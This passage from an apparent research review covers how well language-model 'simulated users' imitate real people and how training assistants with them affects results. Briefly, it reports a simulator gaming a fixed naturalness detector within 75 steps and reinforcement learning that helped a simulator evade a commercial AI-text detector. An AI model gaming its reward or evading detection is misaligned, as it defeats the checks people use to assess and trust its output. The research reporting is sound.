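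Lu and colleagues gave prompted models the first part of a person's shopping session and asked for the next action. The models often kept browsing or bought something when the person had left. They were also less likely to abandon a bad search. One shopper typed "tee conector", then corrected the spelling and searched again, while Claude clicked on a product from the misspelled search. The best prompted model matched the person's next action only 11.9% of the time. The test was demanding because the model had to choose exactly the same product or search words, and it saw the page's text but not its pictures. The missing pictures could explain some wrong clicks, but they don't obviously explain the tendency to buy.

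*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found similar overactivity when it compared models with three months of records from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Real users liked, bought or otherwise responded to what they saw less than 10% of the time, and the models greatly overestimated this rate. In customer-service chats, real users often expressed strong negative emotions, while simulated users stayed mostly neutral or positive. The excessive cooperation that Zhou and colleagues found when comparing simulated users with recruited people therefore also appears in comparisons with real customers.

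The simulated Kuaishou users were also too similar to one another. Among real users, the typical variation within one person's behaviour was about 0.29 times the difference between people, compared with 0.7 to 0.87 times among simulated users. An observer who knew which person the model was imitating could therefore predict much less about what it would do.

### Measuring the range of behaviour

Averages and success rates can miss this kind of sameness. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) argues that researchers often check whether simulated and real conversations lead to similar scores (concurrent validity) without checking whether the conversations themselves are similar (content validity).

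Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared real conversations with simulated ones in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. The real ones were 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI's models. GPT-4o summarised what each person wanted, and each of 24 simulators was given these goals to pursue in new conversations with a different assistant, Qwen3.5-122B.

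A model then described each user's behaviour in general terms, leaving out the topic. The descriptions covered how users made requests, responded to answers, gave background information and expressed themselves, as well as what each message did, such as asking, agreeing or thanking. An embedding model turned each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar lists. A clustering algorithm then used these lists to sort the descriptions into 500 groups. To test the groups, 15 annotators were shown three descriptions at a time, two from the same group and one from another. They picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

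If P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of real and simulated conversations in group c, and M(c) is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS = ½ Σ P(c) ln(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) ln(Q(c)/M(c))

The measure is 0 when each group makes up the same share of real users as of simulated users, and about 0.69 when real and simulated users have no groups in common. For example, if the only groups were terse and chatty, and half of real users but a tenth of simulated ones were terse, it would be about 0.10.

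| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b (fine-tuned) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

With 500 groups and 5,000 conversations on each side, chance alone would give a divergence of about 0.025, so the two sets of real users were practically indistinguishable. No simulator came close to that. UserLM-8b did best on writing, but it had been trained on WildChat, including some of the conversations in the test. Larger models were not reliably better. For example, Llama's 8-billion-parameter model was slightly closer to real users than its 70-billion-parameter one.

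Mehri and colleagues looked at which behaviours Gemini 3.1 Pro got right when simulating users in coding conversations. It reproduced many problem-solving behaviours, such as rejecting a proposed solution, pointing out an error or asking for an alternative. It missed terse messages, blunt commands and businesslike exchanges, and often added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that were rare among real users.

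The simulation probably also missed abrupt departures. The terms most typical of the missed behaviours include "does respond" and "evaluation occurred". The analysis drops common words, probably including "not", so these terms are likely to come from descriptions of people who received an answer and never replied. The simulators had little reason to leave this way, because their instructions were to spread information over several messages and mentioned stopping only when they had reached their goal.

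### Combining simulators

If one simulator wrote only terse requests and another only chatty ones, alternating between them would cover both kinds of user. Mehri and colleagues tested this by choosing one of two simulators at random for each conversation. The table compares each pair with the simulator in it that was closer to real users on its own.

| Pair | Coding: better one alone | Coding: both | Writing: better one alone | Writing: both |
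|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.246 | 0.226 | 0.466 | 0.459 |
| gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.288 | 0.537 | 0.514 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | 0.246 | 0.251 | 0.411 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.297 | 0.346 | 0.545 | 0.572 |

The best pair of simulators for coding closed about 9% of the gap between Gemini alone and the real users. A pair helps when its members make different mistakes, but many simulators behave alike, and a pair can't produce a behaviour that both lack. The researchers didn't test whether an assistant trained or evaluated with a pair does better with people. Still, choosing between two simulators at random takes almost no extra effort, so even a small gain may be worthwhile.

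### Models as measuring instruments

Both the matchmaking study and the WildChat study rely on a model to interpret what users wrote. No person checked the matchmaking labels, and the model may have read too much into a message like "Busy" from a parent who was just busy. When Chen used DeepSeek instead of Claude to label messages from 150 conversations, the difference between buyers and non-buyers was slightly larger. The difference is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one model, but both models could misread short messages in the same way.

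In the WildChat study, the size of the gap depends heavily on the descriptions. When Mehri and colleagues clustered the raw coding conversations instead of the descriptions, Gemini's divergence fell from 0.246 to 0.059. They attribute the lower figure to shared topics and vocabulary, which is plausible because both sets of conversations have the same goals. The rankings of simulators are more robust than the absolute figures, since they changed little with other embedding models and clustering methods.

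In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) give a clearer warning about model judges. They used technical-support chats from a telecommunications company and had GPT-4o-mini rate how coherently customers behaved. It rated its own simulated customers 4.98 out of 5 and real customers 4.52. Human volunteers found the GPT-4o-mini conversations the least realistic of those they compared. Coherence and realism are different qualities, but a developer who relied on the model's ratings would have chosen the simulator that people found least realistic.

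### What the logs can't contain

People's behaviour depends partly on the assistant they use. The WildChat users talked to older OpenAI models, while the simulators talked to Qwen. If the older models made more mistakes, real users had more to correct and more reason to leave. The comparison between two sets of real users doesn't account for this, because both used the older models. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from the difference in assistants, as Mehri and colleagues acknowledge. Teacher forcing avoids this problem but tests only one message at a time.

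Logs also reflect the people who used the service. Chen's customers all came from one company and were parents negotiating for their children in a culture where people often refuse indirectly. WildChat's users probably include unusually many software developers, and the study used only English conversations. Simulators trained on such logs may inherit these limits.

A log also can't show what the parent who wrote "Busy" would have written if the assistant had asked a question instead of making a pitch. Sales assistants may pitch more often to customers who already seem interested, so if real parents show interest after a pitch, the pitch didn't necessarily cause it. To find out, a company has to randomly assign customers to different assistants, which is called an A/B test.

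Online shops run many such tests. *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) had simulated shoppers browse two versions of a shop's design at the e-commerce company Shopify. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of adding items to the basket would rise or fall in 77% of cases, compared with about half for guessing. Predicting the size of an effect may be harder. *UserArena* (2026) compared simulators with one live test of two product-ranking methods. The most accurate simulator reproduced 71% of the real change in click rates, and several others reproduced less than 30%. Two general-purpose models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overestimated the change. Neither study involved conversations, where each of the assistant's replies can change what the customer does next.

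## Attempts to build more faithful simulated users

Prompted simulators tend to be too polite, thorough and patient, and too slow to end a conversation. Companies train most of these habits into chat models because they suit an assistant. Remedies range from writing a better prompt, which needs no human data, to training a model on about a thousand messages from one person.

### Why a good assistant makes a poor user

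*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chat models could stay in the role of a user. In one test, GPT-4o played a user asking a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o gave one about 61% of the time, although someone who really wanted to know would have no answer to give. In another test, the assistant suggested talking about something else, and GPT-4o dropped its original question in 29% of cases. It also almost never ended a conversation at the point where the real user had.

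An assistant should answer when asked and be open to suggestions, but a user has to be more stubborn, because only the user knows what they want. A user also has to notice when the work isn't done. In an example from Zhou and colleagues' study of simulators for interactive agents, a user had asked for image files. One agent delivered them and another only explained how to make them, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

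Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, though they compared only a few models. Their training experiments give firmer evidence that assistant training makes a model worse at simulating users. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts what people wrote. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting each word or word fragment was, on average, as hard as picking from ten equally likely options. Even after fine-tuning on human messages from more than 300,000 conversations, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had started as an assistant had a perplexity of 27. The version that started from raw text prediction, fine-tuned on the same messages, scored between 7 and 15, depending on whether it was given the user's goal.

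### Directions that models overact

The easiest remedy is to describe a more difficult customer, as τ-bench does when it makes a customer named Mei Davis sad and very brief. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that many models exaggerate when following such instructions. When the instructions described the customer as extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B added stage directions such as "\*sobbing\*", while GPT-4o just wrote that it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the benchmark's emotional instructions and 514 without them.

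When the researchers removed these directions, the assistant's average success rate in the shop rose from 61.4% to 68.4% across six simulators. They say the directions had made the tasks artificially difficult. But overacting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the largest rise, 16.7 points, came with GPT-4o as the simulator, and the directions had hardly affected its wording. Removing the directions may also have removed some legitimate difficulty, such as a customer's insistence on a refund.

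Instructions for simulated users aren't necessarily subtler when a program writes them. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, a program generates personas and improves them step by step. One persona requires the simulated customer to ignore the assistant's greeting, give details one at a time and make the assistant find his address. Real customers do forget things, but usually not deliberately.

*Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated customers by features of their language rather than by adjectives such as "anxious". The prompt for an anxious customer specifies high rates of hedging and polite phrases, and medium-length messages. It sets eight such features to none, low, medium or high, and adds rules against sounding like an assistant. The researchers then counted the features in simulated calls and chats with five customer-service systems, and used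 Kendall's τ to check whether, for example, the personas meant to hedge most actually did.

For GPT-5-mini, the average τ rose from 0.15 with adjectives to 0.57 with rates, and for Claude Opus 5 it rose from 0.24 to 0.63. Most of the gain came from the rates, since removing the rules against sounding like an assistant in a separate run with GPT-5-mini lowered τ only from 0.62 to 0.49. With Google's models, τ stayed near zero under both kinds of prompt. Konnelly and colleagues take this to mean that those models are hard to steer, but τ could also be that low because the models never received the persona.

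The method needs no human data, and the study didn't compare its simulated customers with real ones. A linguist chose the rates by hand, so a high score means the model followed the specification, even if real people don't talk that way. The models often followed it mechanically, for example by putting "um" at the start of a sentence or repeating "Thank you so much!"

### Profiles taken from real chats

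Zhu and colleagues based their personas on real people. They had GPT-4o read the WildChat conversations of 7,275 users and write up to 15 commands for each user, most with examples in the user's own words. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, and one of its examples is "hmm i think the older people". The examples show the simulator how far to take a command, which helps to prevent caricature.

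In a test on 600 conversations, GPT-4o judged whether the simulated user matched the real one in five respects. Profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without profiles. Across the other four respects, profiles raised the average from 6.9% to 33.3%, a large improvement, but the simulator still failed about two times out of three.

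Even this result may be inflated. To avoid revealing the answer, the researchers removed examples quoted from the conversation they wanted to reproduce but kept the commands GPT-4o had inferred from it. Only 70 of the 600 profiles came entirely from other conversations.

On τ-bench, giving the simulated user a randomly chosen profile lowered the assistant's success by 3.2 points on the airline tasks and 3.5 on the retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues call this a realistic stress test. In one of their examples, a terse customer asks the assistant to cancel "the reservations as listed" without saying which two he means, and the assistant cancels four. A terse person with two flights to cancel would probably still say which ones. Some of the added difficulty may therefore come from a simulator that imitates a style at the expense of the task. The study did not compare the simulator with human customers.

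### Training on the human side of the conversation

Naous and colleagues trained a model to write users' messages directly. Their UserLM-8b learned from 343,951 WildChat conversations. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted, and the researchers split the conversation into training examples. Here is an invented conversation in which the user sends two messages and leaves:

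| What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|
| The goal: "get help with a cover letter" | "cover letter for bakery job no experience" |
| The goal, the first message and the assistant's draft | "shorter" |
| The goal and the whole conversation | A marker that ends the conversation |

A conversation with K user messages yields K + 1 examples, and all the conversations together yield just over a million. The goals are deliberately vague because the simulator would mostly repeat a detailed one. A developer still needs a goal to choose what the conversation is about.

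On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for the chat version of Llama at the same size. When the assistant asked UserLM-8b to answer the question it had posed as the user, it stayed in role 94% of the time. It was also far better than GPT-4o at ending conversations where people had, scoring 63.5 out of 100 compared with 1.4 on F1, which penalizes both missed and false endings.

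Naous and colleagues had UserLM-8b play a user asking GPT-4o for help with 65 mathematics and programming tasks, ten times each. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of the tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers consider the lower figure the more realistic estimate.

That is possible, but nobody measured GPT-4o's success with people on these tasks. UserLM-8b also conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with around 85% for the prompted simulators, so the assistant sometimes had less information. UserLM-8b often made up requirements too, such as naming a function "rabbit" or avoiding Python's built-in minimum and maximum. An assistant that follows an invented requirement could fail a test written for the original task, although real users also change their minds.

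### Modelling what users think

Predicting a person's exact words may be the wrong aim, since different words, such as "not a good start" and "bad idea", can express the same opinion. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned on people's replies often copied surface features such as emojis while getting the opinion backwards. It therefore trained a simulator to infer the state of mind behind a reply, divided into beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and manner of communication.

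During training, the simulator writes several descriptions of something such as a person's stance on a news story. A judge, GPT-5-mini, compares them with what the person wrote and scores each one. Group-relative policy optimisation then makes the higher-scoring descriptions more likely. The simulator is rewarded for its replies in the same way, and learns to reason about the person's state of mind before answering.

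Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on news comments, book reviews, personal advice, political blogs, emails and chats with assistants. A different judge scored how many of the real reply's main points and attitudes the simulated reply shared. HumanLM averaged 13.2%, while the best alternatives averaged about 10%. In chats with assistants, the use most relevant to this report, it scored 6.1%, barely above ordinary reinforcement learning at 5.8%.

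The researchers also asked 111 people to reply to a Reddit post and then compare three simulated replies with their own. They judged HumanLM's reply the most similar 41.4% of the time, and the other two 30.6% and 27.9% of the time. This is a better test than most because the person being imitated does the judging, but it involves a single comment rather than a conversation.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), the hidden state is the user's opinion of the assistant. Before each message, the simulator writes a private thought, gives a rating from 1 to 5, notes whether the assistant followed the instruction and whether the user will criticise or praise it, and adds a few words of feedback. WildChat doesn't include any of this, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred it from the conversations, finding criticism in 14% of users' turns and praise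 in 1%.

Because these labels are a model's guesses, the most useful check is against the ratings that people gave in *SimulatorArena*. At 12 billion parameters, a prompted model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.30 and a trained model's at 0.40. At 27 billion, the correlations were closer, at 0.34 and 0.38. The hidden state also did not help in every respect, since simulators fine-tuned without it were slightly better at criticising the assistant when real users had done so.

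The researchers also used the simulators to train a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its reward came either from a separate judge or from the simulated user's own rating. They then tested it on 1,024 tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked how many of each task's requirements the assistant met.

| Simulated user in training | Source of reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 28.8% |
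| Prompted | Judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Its own rating | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned, no hidden state | Judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with hidden state | Judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned, with hidden state | Its own rating | 41.4% |

Training helped a great deal, but the choice of simulator and reward made a difference of less than 2 points. Scores for the same assistant varied by up to about 1 point when its answers were resampled, and repeating the training could add more variation. No people used the assistants, and the model that graded them had also written the simulator's hidden states. The saving in computation is more convincing, as training without the separate judge took less than half as much.

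### Rewarding two things at once

Fine-tuned simulators sound human but wander off the task, while prompted ones stay on task but sound like assistants. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, tried to get both qualities with UserLM-2.0. They fine-tuned a model on WildChat much as before, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

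reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulated user copies its goal, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the goal's parts that the simulated user has conveyed. Naturalness is 1 if a small detector model classifies the simulated user's messages as written by a real person, and 0 if not. Termination is +0.2 for ending the conversation after conveying everything, −0.2 for ending it too soon and 0 for not ending it.

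Suppose the goal has four parts. A simulator that conveys three of them naturally and then leaves scores 0.75 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.55. One that conveys all four in stilted prose and ends properly scores 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2. A simulator that copies out the goal scores 0.

The detector has to be updated as the simulator trains. The simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward against a fixed detector within 75 training steps by writing fewer, longer messages, so Gul and colleagues retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. Simulators trained with a fixed detector or a chat model judging naturalness ended up sounding less human than one trained with no reward for naturalness.

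A conversation counted as valid in the final test only if it passed the quality check, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the goal and fooled at least one of three detectors. Requiring all four from the same conversation is sensible, because a simulator that was natural in half its conversations and complete in the other half could have good averages without producing a single usable conversation.

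| | Average coverage | Fooled a detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100.0% | 80.2% |

This is a large improvement on the best earlier simulator, which scored 14.1%. The remaining gap with real users depends on how many parts the goal has. With one-part goals, UserLM-2.0 did about as well as people (91% valid against 88%), but with seven-part goals it scored 13% against their 82%. Real users have an advantage on coverage because the researchers extracted the goals from those users' own conversations. But they were also much more concise, using 34 words per part of the goal, compared with 59 for UserLM-2.0.

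The gain in naturalness is less certain than the table suggests. The strictest of the three detectors was trained separately for each simulator, to learn its habits. On average, it gave UserLM-2.0's conversations a 25% chance of being real before reinforcement learning and 9% afterwards, compared with 96% for those of real users. Reinforcement learning made UserLM-2.0 better at following tasks and at evading a commercial AI detector, but easier for this detector to recognise.

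### Imitating one person

UserLM-2.0 imitates WildChat users in general. To imitate a particular one, a simulator needs a description of that person or training on their messages. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to write the description. The model reads a conversation and describes the user's task and behaviour separately, so that a developer can give the same simulated user a new task. During training, a simulator acts on the description, and a judge compares the result with the original conversation and explains what the description missed. UserRepGen-4B then writes an improved description and learns to produce it on the first attempt.

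The trained model's descriptions scored 4.95 on a ten-point scale of similarity to the original conversation, while GPT-5.5's scored 3.90. The trained model wrote less about users being "goal-oriented" and more about what they did, such as adding requirements one at a time.

Mehri and colleagues also found that a description of someone's behaviour in one conversation helps to simulate that person in another, but only modestly. Even a description of a different person was much better than none, so a good deal of the benefit comes from making the simulator less like an assistant. The descriptions did capture something individual, though. When GPT-5.4 mini was given one conversation and had to pick which of four others was by the same user, it was right 51% of the time using the descriptions and 44% using the full conversations, compared with 25% by chance. The descriptions therefore also create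 a privacy risk by making anonymous chats easier to link.

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, trained a separate simulator for each of five volunteers who had chatted with role-playing characters. Each volunteer supplied around 1,000 messages. Each simulator has no written profile of the person and learns only from those messages, including when to end the conversation by writing a marker.

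A judge then tried to tell each volunteer's real next message from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated message for the real one 56% of the time, compared with 18% for a prompted model and 24% for one with a written profile. Perfect imitation would give 50%. For one volunteer the figure was 68%, so the judge often found the simulated message more convincing than the real one. The test included only cases where the simulator wrote something, so it doesn't measure whether the simulators stop writing at the right time.

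### Why a simulator can win one test and lose another

These projects measured success in different ways:

| Method | Human data | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Style rates | None | Does the style follow the specification? |
| RealUserSim | Chats by 7,275 people | Does a judge think the simulated and real users match? |
| UserLM-8b | 343,951 conversations | How predictable are people's messages? |
| HumanLM | 216,000 replies, with some held back for testing | Do the replies share main points and attitudes? |
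| Latent feedback | About 130,000 conversations | Do criticism and ratings match people's? |
| UserLM-2.0 | About 199,000 conversations, with some held back for testing | Is a conversation both complete and natural? |
| UserRepGen-4B | 3,200 conversations, some of them simulated | How similar is the conversation to the original? |
| One model per person | About 1,000 messages each | Can a judge spot the real message? |

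None of these tests measures whether an assistant succeeds as often with the simulated user as with people. This helps explain why earlier fine-tuned simulators did poorly on τ-bench, where GPT-5.2 succeeded less often with them than with recruited participants. A model like UserLM-8b learns from goals a few words long, but a τ-bench customer's instructions are much more detailed. If a simulator gets each of five details right 90% of the time, independently, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. Even a perfect assistant would then fail about four in ten conversations, however human the messages sounded. Konnelly and colleagues planned to include UserLM-8b in their customer-service tests but found it too unstable.

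An average such as the User-Sim Index can hide this kind of failure, and a method can also score better when the test resembles its training. *CUEing User Simulators* compared several methods on customer-service tasks. The personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* scored highest on one measure of naturalness, but their developers had optimised them using the same list of features that the measure uses. Two measures of how well a simulator imitates a particular person also gave conflicting results. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite playing the user, those personas scored 0.29 for similarity of writing style, and the study's own method scored 0.27. When a model judged the match between whole conversations, the personas scored 0.05 and the study's method scored 0.38.

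The choice of assistant also matters when testing a simulated user. Gul and colleagues trained and tested UserLM-2.0 with the same assistant, Qwen3.5-9B. Google Research's *ConvApparel* introduces a harder test, in which a simulator trained on conversations with helpful assistants talks to a frustrating one. A simulator that has only learned how people respond to good answers may stay calm when a real person would complain or leave. This is especially important when the simulator is used to train an assistant, because a half-trained assistant makes mistakes that a finished product would not, and the simulated user has to react to them believably.

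## Training experiments that change only the simulated user

A developer can test whether a more faithful simulator is worth the effort by training the same assistant several times, changing only the simulated user, and asking people which trained assistant they prefer. An easier test is to pair the trained assistants with simulators that weren't used in their training. This can reveal that an assistant has learned one simulator's quirks, but it can't show that people would benefit, because the new simulators may also behave unlike real people.

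### Early tests with people

In 2019 Carroll and colleagues trained AI players for *Overcooked*, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. According to Suh and colleagues, a player trained with a model that imitated human players cooperated well with real people. AI players that learn only from one another can settle on conventions that people don't understand.

*Virtual-Taobao* (2018) used simulated shoppers to train search-ranking systems for a Chinese shopping site. The simulated shoppers learned from hundreds of millions of customer records, and the systems trained on them beat conventional methods on the live site.

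*CollabLLM* (2025) trained a chat assistant by rewarding replies that helped the rest of a conversation with a prompted simulator. In a study with 201 people, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Training with a prompted simulator can therefore improve an assistant in ways people value. But the participants didn't compare assistants trained with different simulators, so the study doesn't show whether a more realistic simulator would have improved the assistant more.

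### The same assistant, different simulators

Suh and colleagues made that comparison. Every training run started from the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and used the same judges and the same algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation. One 14-billion-parameter model served as the basis for all the simulated users:

| Simulator | How it plays the user |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt | Follows instructions to act as a person with a given goal |
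| Real opening | Continues from a first message that a real WildChat user wrote |
| Persona | Receives a randomly chosen trait, such as impatience |
| Fine-tuned | Continues from a real first message, after training on the human side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations |

The simulated user could send up to five messages, and the assistant had to work out the user's goal from them. Two judges, who knew the goal, then scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward.

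In the human test, 283 people recruited through Prolific worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each participant saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, picked the better one and continued the conversation from there. The test included the untrained assistant and the ones trained with the basic prompt and the fine-tuned simulator. A tie counts as half a win.

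| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned simulator against no training | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against basic prompt | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |
| Basic prompt against no training | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |

Training with the basic prompt made no difference that people could detect, although the interval does not rule out a small one. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a modest but clear improvement. Participants often described the resulting assistant's writing as personal and natural, though some found it too long or too literary. They liked the complete drafts from the assistant trained with the basic prompt but often found them stiff and full of bullet points.

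In the side-by-side comparison, each assistant often had to continue from a draft the other had written, so the results show which assistant wrote better individual replies, not which would have led to a better finished document. The researchers also trained only one assistant with each simulator, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

The human test also combined two changes, because the fine-tuned simulator started from real opening messages and the simulator with the basic prompt didn't. WildBench, an automated test that included all five assistants, helps separate them. It contains 1,024 real conversations held back from the WildChat release. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and a new set of judges checks it against about 11 requirements.

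| Simulator used in training | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Basic prompt | 53.6% |
| Real opening | 56.6% |
| Persona | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% |

Real opening messages alone account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the basic prompt and the fine-tuned simulator. Participants' preference may therefore come partly from more realistic first requests, which any developer with a collection of real questions could add to a prompted simulator. Fine-tuning still added 4.9 points when both simulators started from real messages.

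WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator, which learned from other conversations in the same collection. The human study doesn't have this problem, but it only covered writing. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the basic prompt was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and there was no clear difference in mathematics or coding. Training with a more realistic simulated user probably doesn't teach an assistant to solve equations it couldn't already solve.

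### Larger simulators

Suh and colleagues then varied the size of the simulators. The prompted simulators in this table use personas and a newer model family than the fine-tuned ones.

| Simulator's parameters | Prompted: requirements met | Fine-tuned: requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Not tested | 60.7% |
| 14 billion | 57.5% | 61.5% |
| 32 billion | 59.2% | 64.8% |

They conclude that a larger model makes a better training partner only if it has learned from people. They say this is because a larger chat model writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user, while a larger fine-tuned model predicts more accurately what people will write.

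The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the conclusion suggests. In direct comparisons, the assistant trained with the prompted 32-billion-parameter simulator beat the one trained with the prompted 14-billion-parameter simulator 53.3% of the time (±2.7 points), which points to a small benefit from size. Among the fine-tuned simulators, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no clear difference, and only the 32-billion-parameter one stood out. Developers may find it more useful that the smallest fine-tuned simulator did at least about as well as a prompted one more than four times its size.

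### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

The same assistants also talked to simulators they hadn't trained with. In the next table, rows show the simulator used in the test and columns show how the assistant was trained. The judges that had supplied the reward in training gave the scores, which run from 0 to 100. "Fine-tuned 2" is a second fine-tuned simulator. It learned from WildChat conversations that weren't in the first one's data, and no assistant trained with it.

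| Simulator in the test | No training | Basic prompt | Real opening | Persona | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned 2 | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others. Within each row, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator came first. When tested with the basic-prompt simulator, it even matched the assistant trained with that simulator. A developer who tested each assistant only with its own training partner would see four large improvements and little reason to prefer one simulator over another.

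The gap also depended on conversation length. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, every assistant did worse in later turns, but the one trained with real openings and a prompted simulator declined faster. This fits the theory that a simulator's small errors add up over a conversation. With the prompted simulator as the user, scores stayed nearly flat.

Cross-simulator testing ranked the same assistant first as the human participants did, but it badly overstated how much training with the basic prompt had helped. The assistant trained that way scored 20 points higher than the untrained one when tested with the simulator from its training, and about 12 points higher with either fine-tuned simulator, but people saw no improvement. A likely reason is that the same judges scored both training and testing, so an assistant that had learned what they reward could still score well with a different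 simulated user. With the new judges on WildBench, that assistant's gain was only 2.5 points, although the two scales measure different things.

Suh and colleagues suggest starting each rollout from part of a real conversation and simulating only the next few turns, so that a fine-tuned simulator stays close to the kind of conversation it learned from. But this makes it harder to teach an assistant to ask a clarifying question, which uses up a turn immediately and may only help several turns later.

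### How MIMESIS learned to be difficult

*MIMESIS* also trains assistants with a simulator that was trained on human conversations, but it tests them on other simulators instead of people. Its developers, most of them at Meta, built the simulator in three stages.

The model first learned to predict the next human message from 21.2 million examples. Recorded messages don't include the thoughts behind them, so after this training the model largely stopped reasoning before it answered. On one test, its typical reasoning shrank from 540 words to 56, and its accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.7%.

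The next stage used 2,155 conversations in which people had noted why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. The simulator learned to write this kind of private thought before each message. With this stage included, the finished simulator reasoned at length again and scored 63.0% on the same test.

Finally, reinforcement learning trained the simulator on 24 tasks at once, one of which was to practise 13 difficult behaviours. GPT-5.6 had identified them from the 2,155 conversations and the participants' notes:

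| Type of difficulty | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Missing information | Judging by an unstated standard; not answering a clarifying question; leaving something out and then blaming the assistant |
| Changing requests | Adding requirements after progress; switching to another task; adding restrictions that rule out the proposed solution; contradicting an earlier statement |
| Unworkable requests | Insisting on something unavailable; relying on a false claim; packing too many demands into one message |
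| Attitude | Complaining impatiently without saying what is wrong; belittling the assistant; dropping the matter before it is resolved |

The unstated standard appeared 285 times, three times as often as any other behaviour. An assistant can't find these cases by reading transcripts, because the decisive objection may appear only in the person's notes.

The simulator practised as a customer in support scenarios, a third of which called for no special behaviour. A judge scored from 0 to 1 whether the assigned behaviour appeared (*e*), whether it came at a suitable moment (*p*), whether it sounded natural (*n*) and whether it fitted the facts of the scenario (*c*):

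reward = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

The reward is halved if the simulator announces the behaviour instead of acting it out. Early in training, the 9-billion-parameter version did this in 41% of its conversations, with lines such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now...", but it soon stopped. The small weight on *c* may be a more lasting problem, because a natural and well-timed performance that completely contradicted the scenario would still receive a reward of 0.9.

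The finished simulator can also exaggerate a customer's traits. In one τ-bench task, the customer prefers not to share personal information unless necessary. A human participant asked why the assistant needed a name and postcode, then gave both. The 9-billion-parameter simulator kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer. The 4-billion-parameter version hesitated and then cooperated, much as the person had.

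### Turning the user's thoughts into coaching

An ordinary reward measures how well a conversation went, but doesn't show what the assistant should have done differently. *MIMESIS* uses the simulator's private thoughts to provide that feedback. After a conversation, a coaching model reads one of the assistant's replies, the simulated user's thought about it and the user's next message. It then writes a short note on how the reply could have been better.

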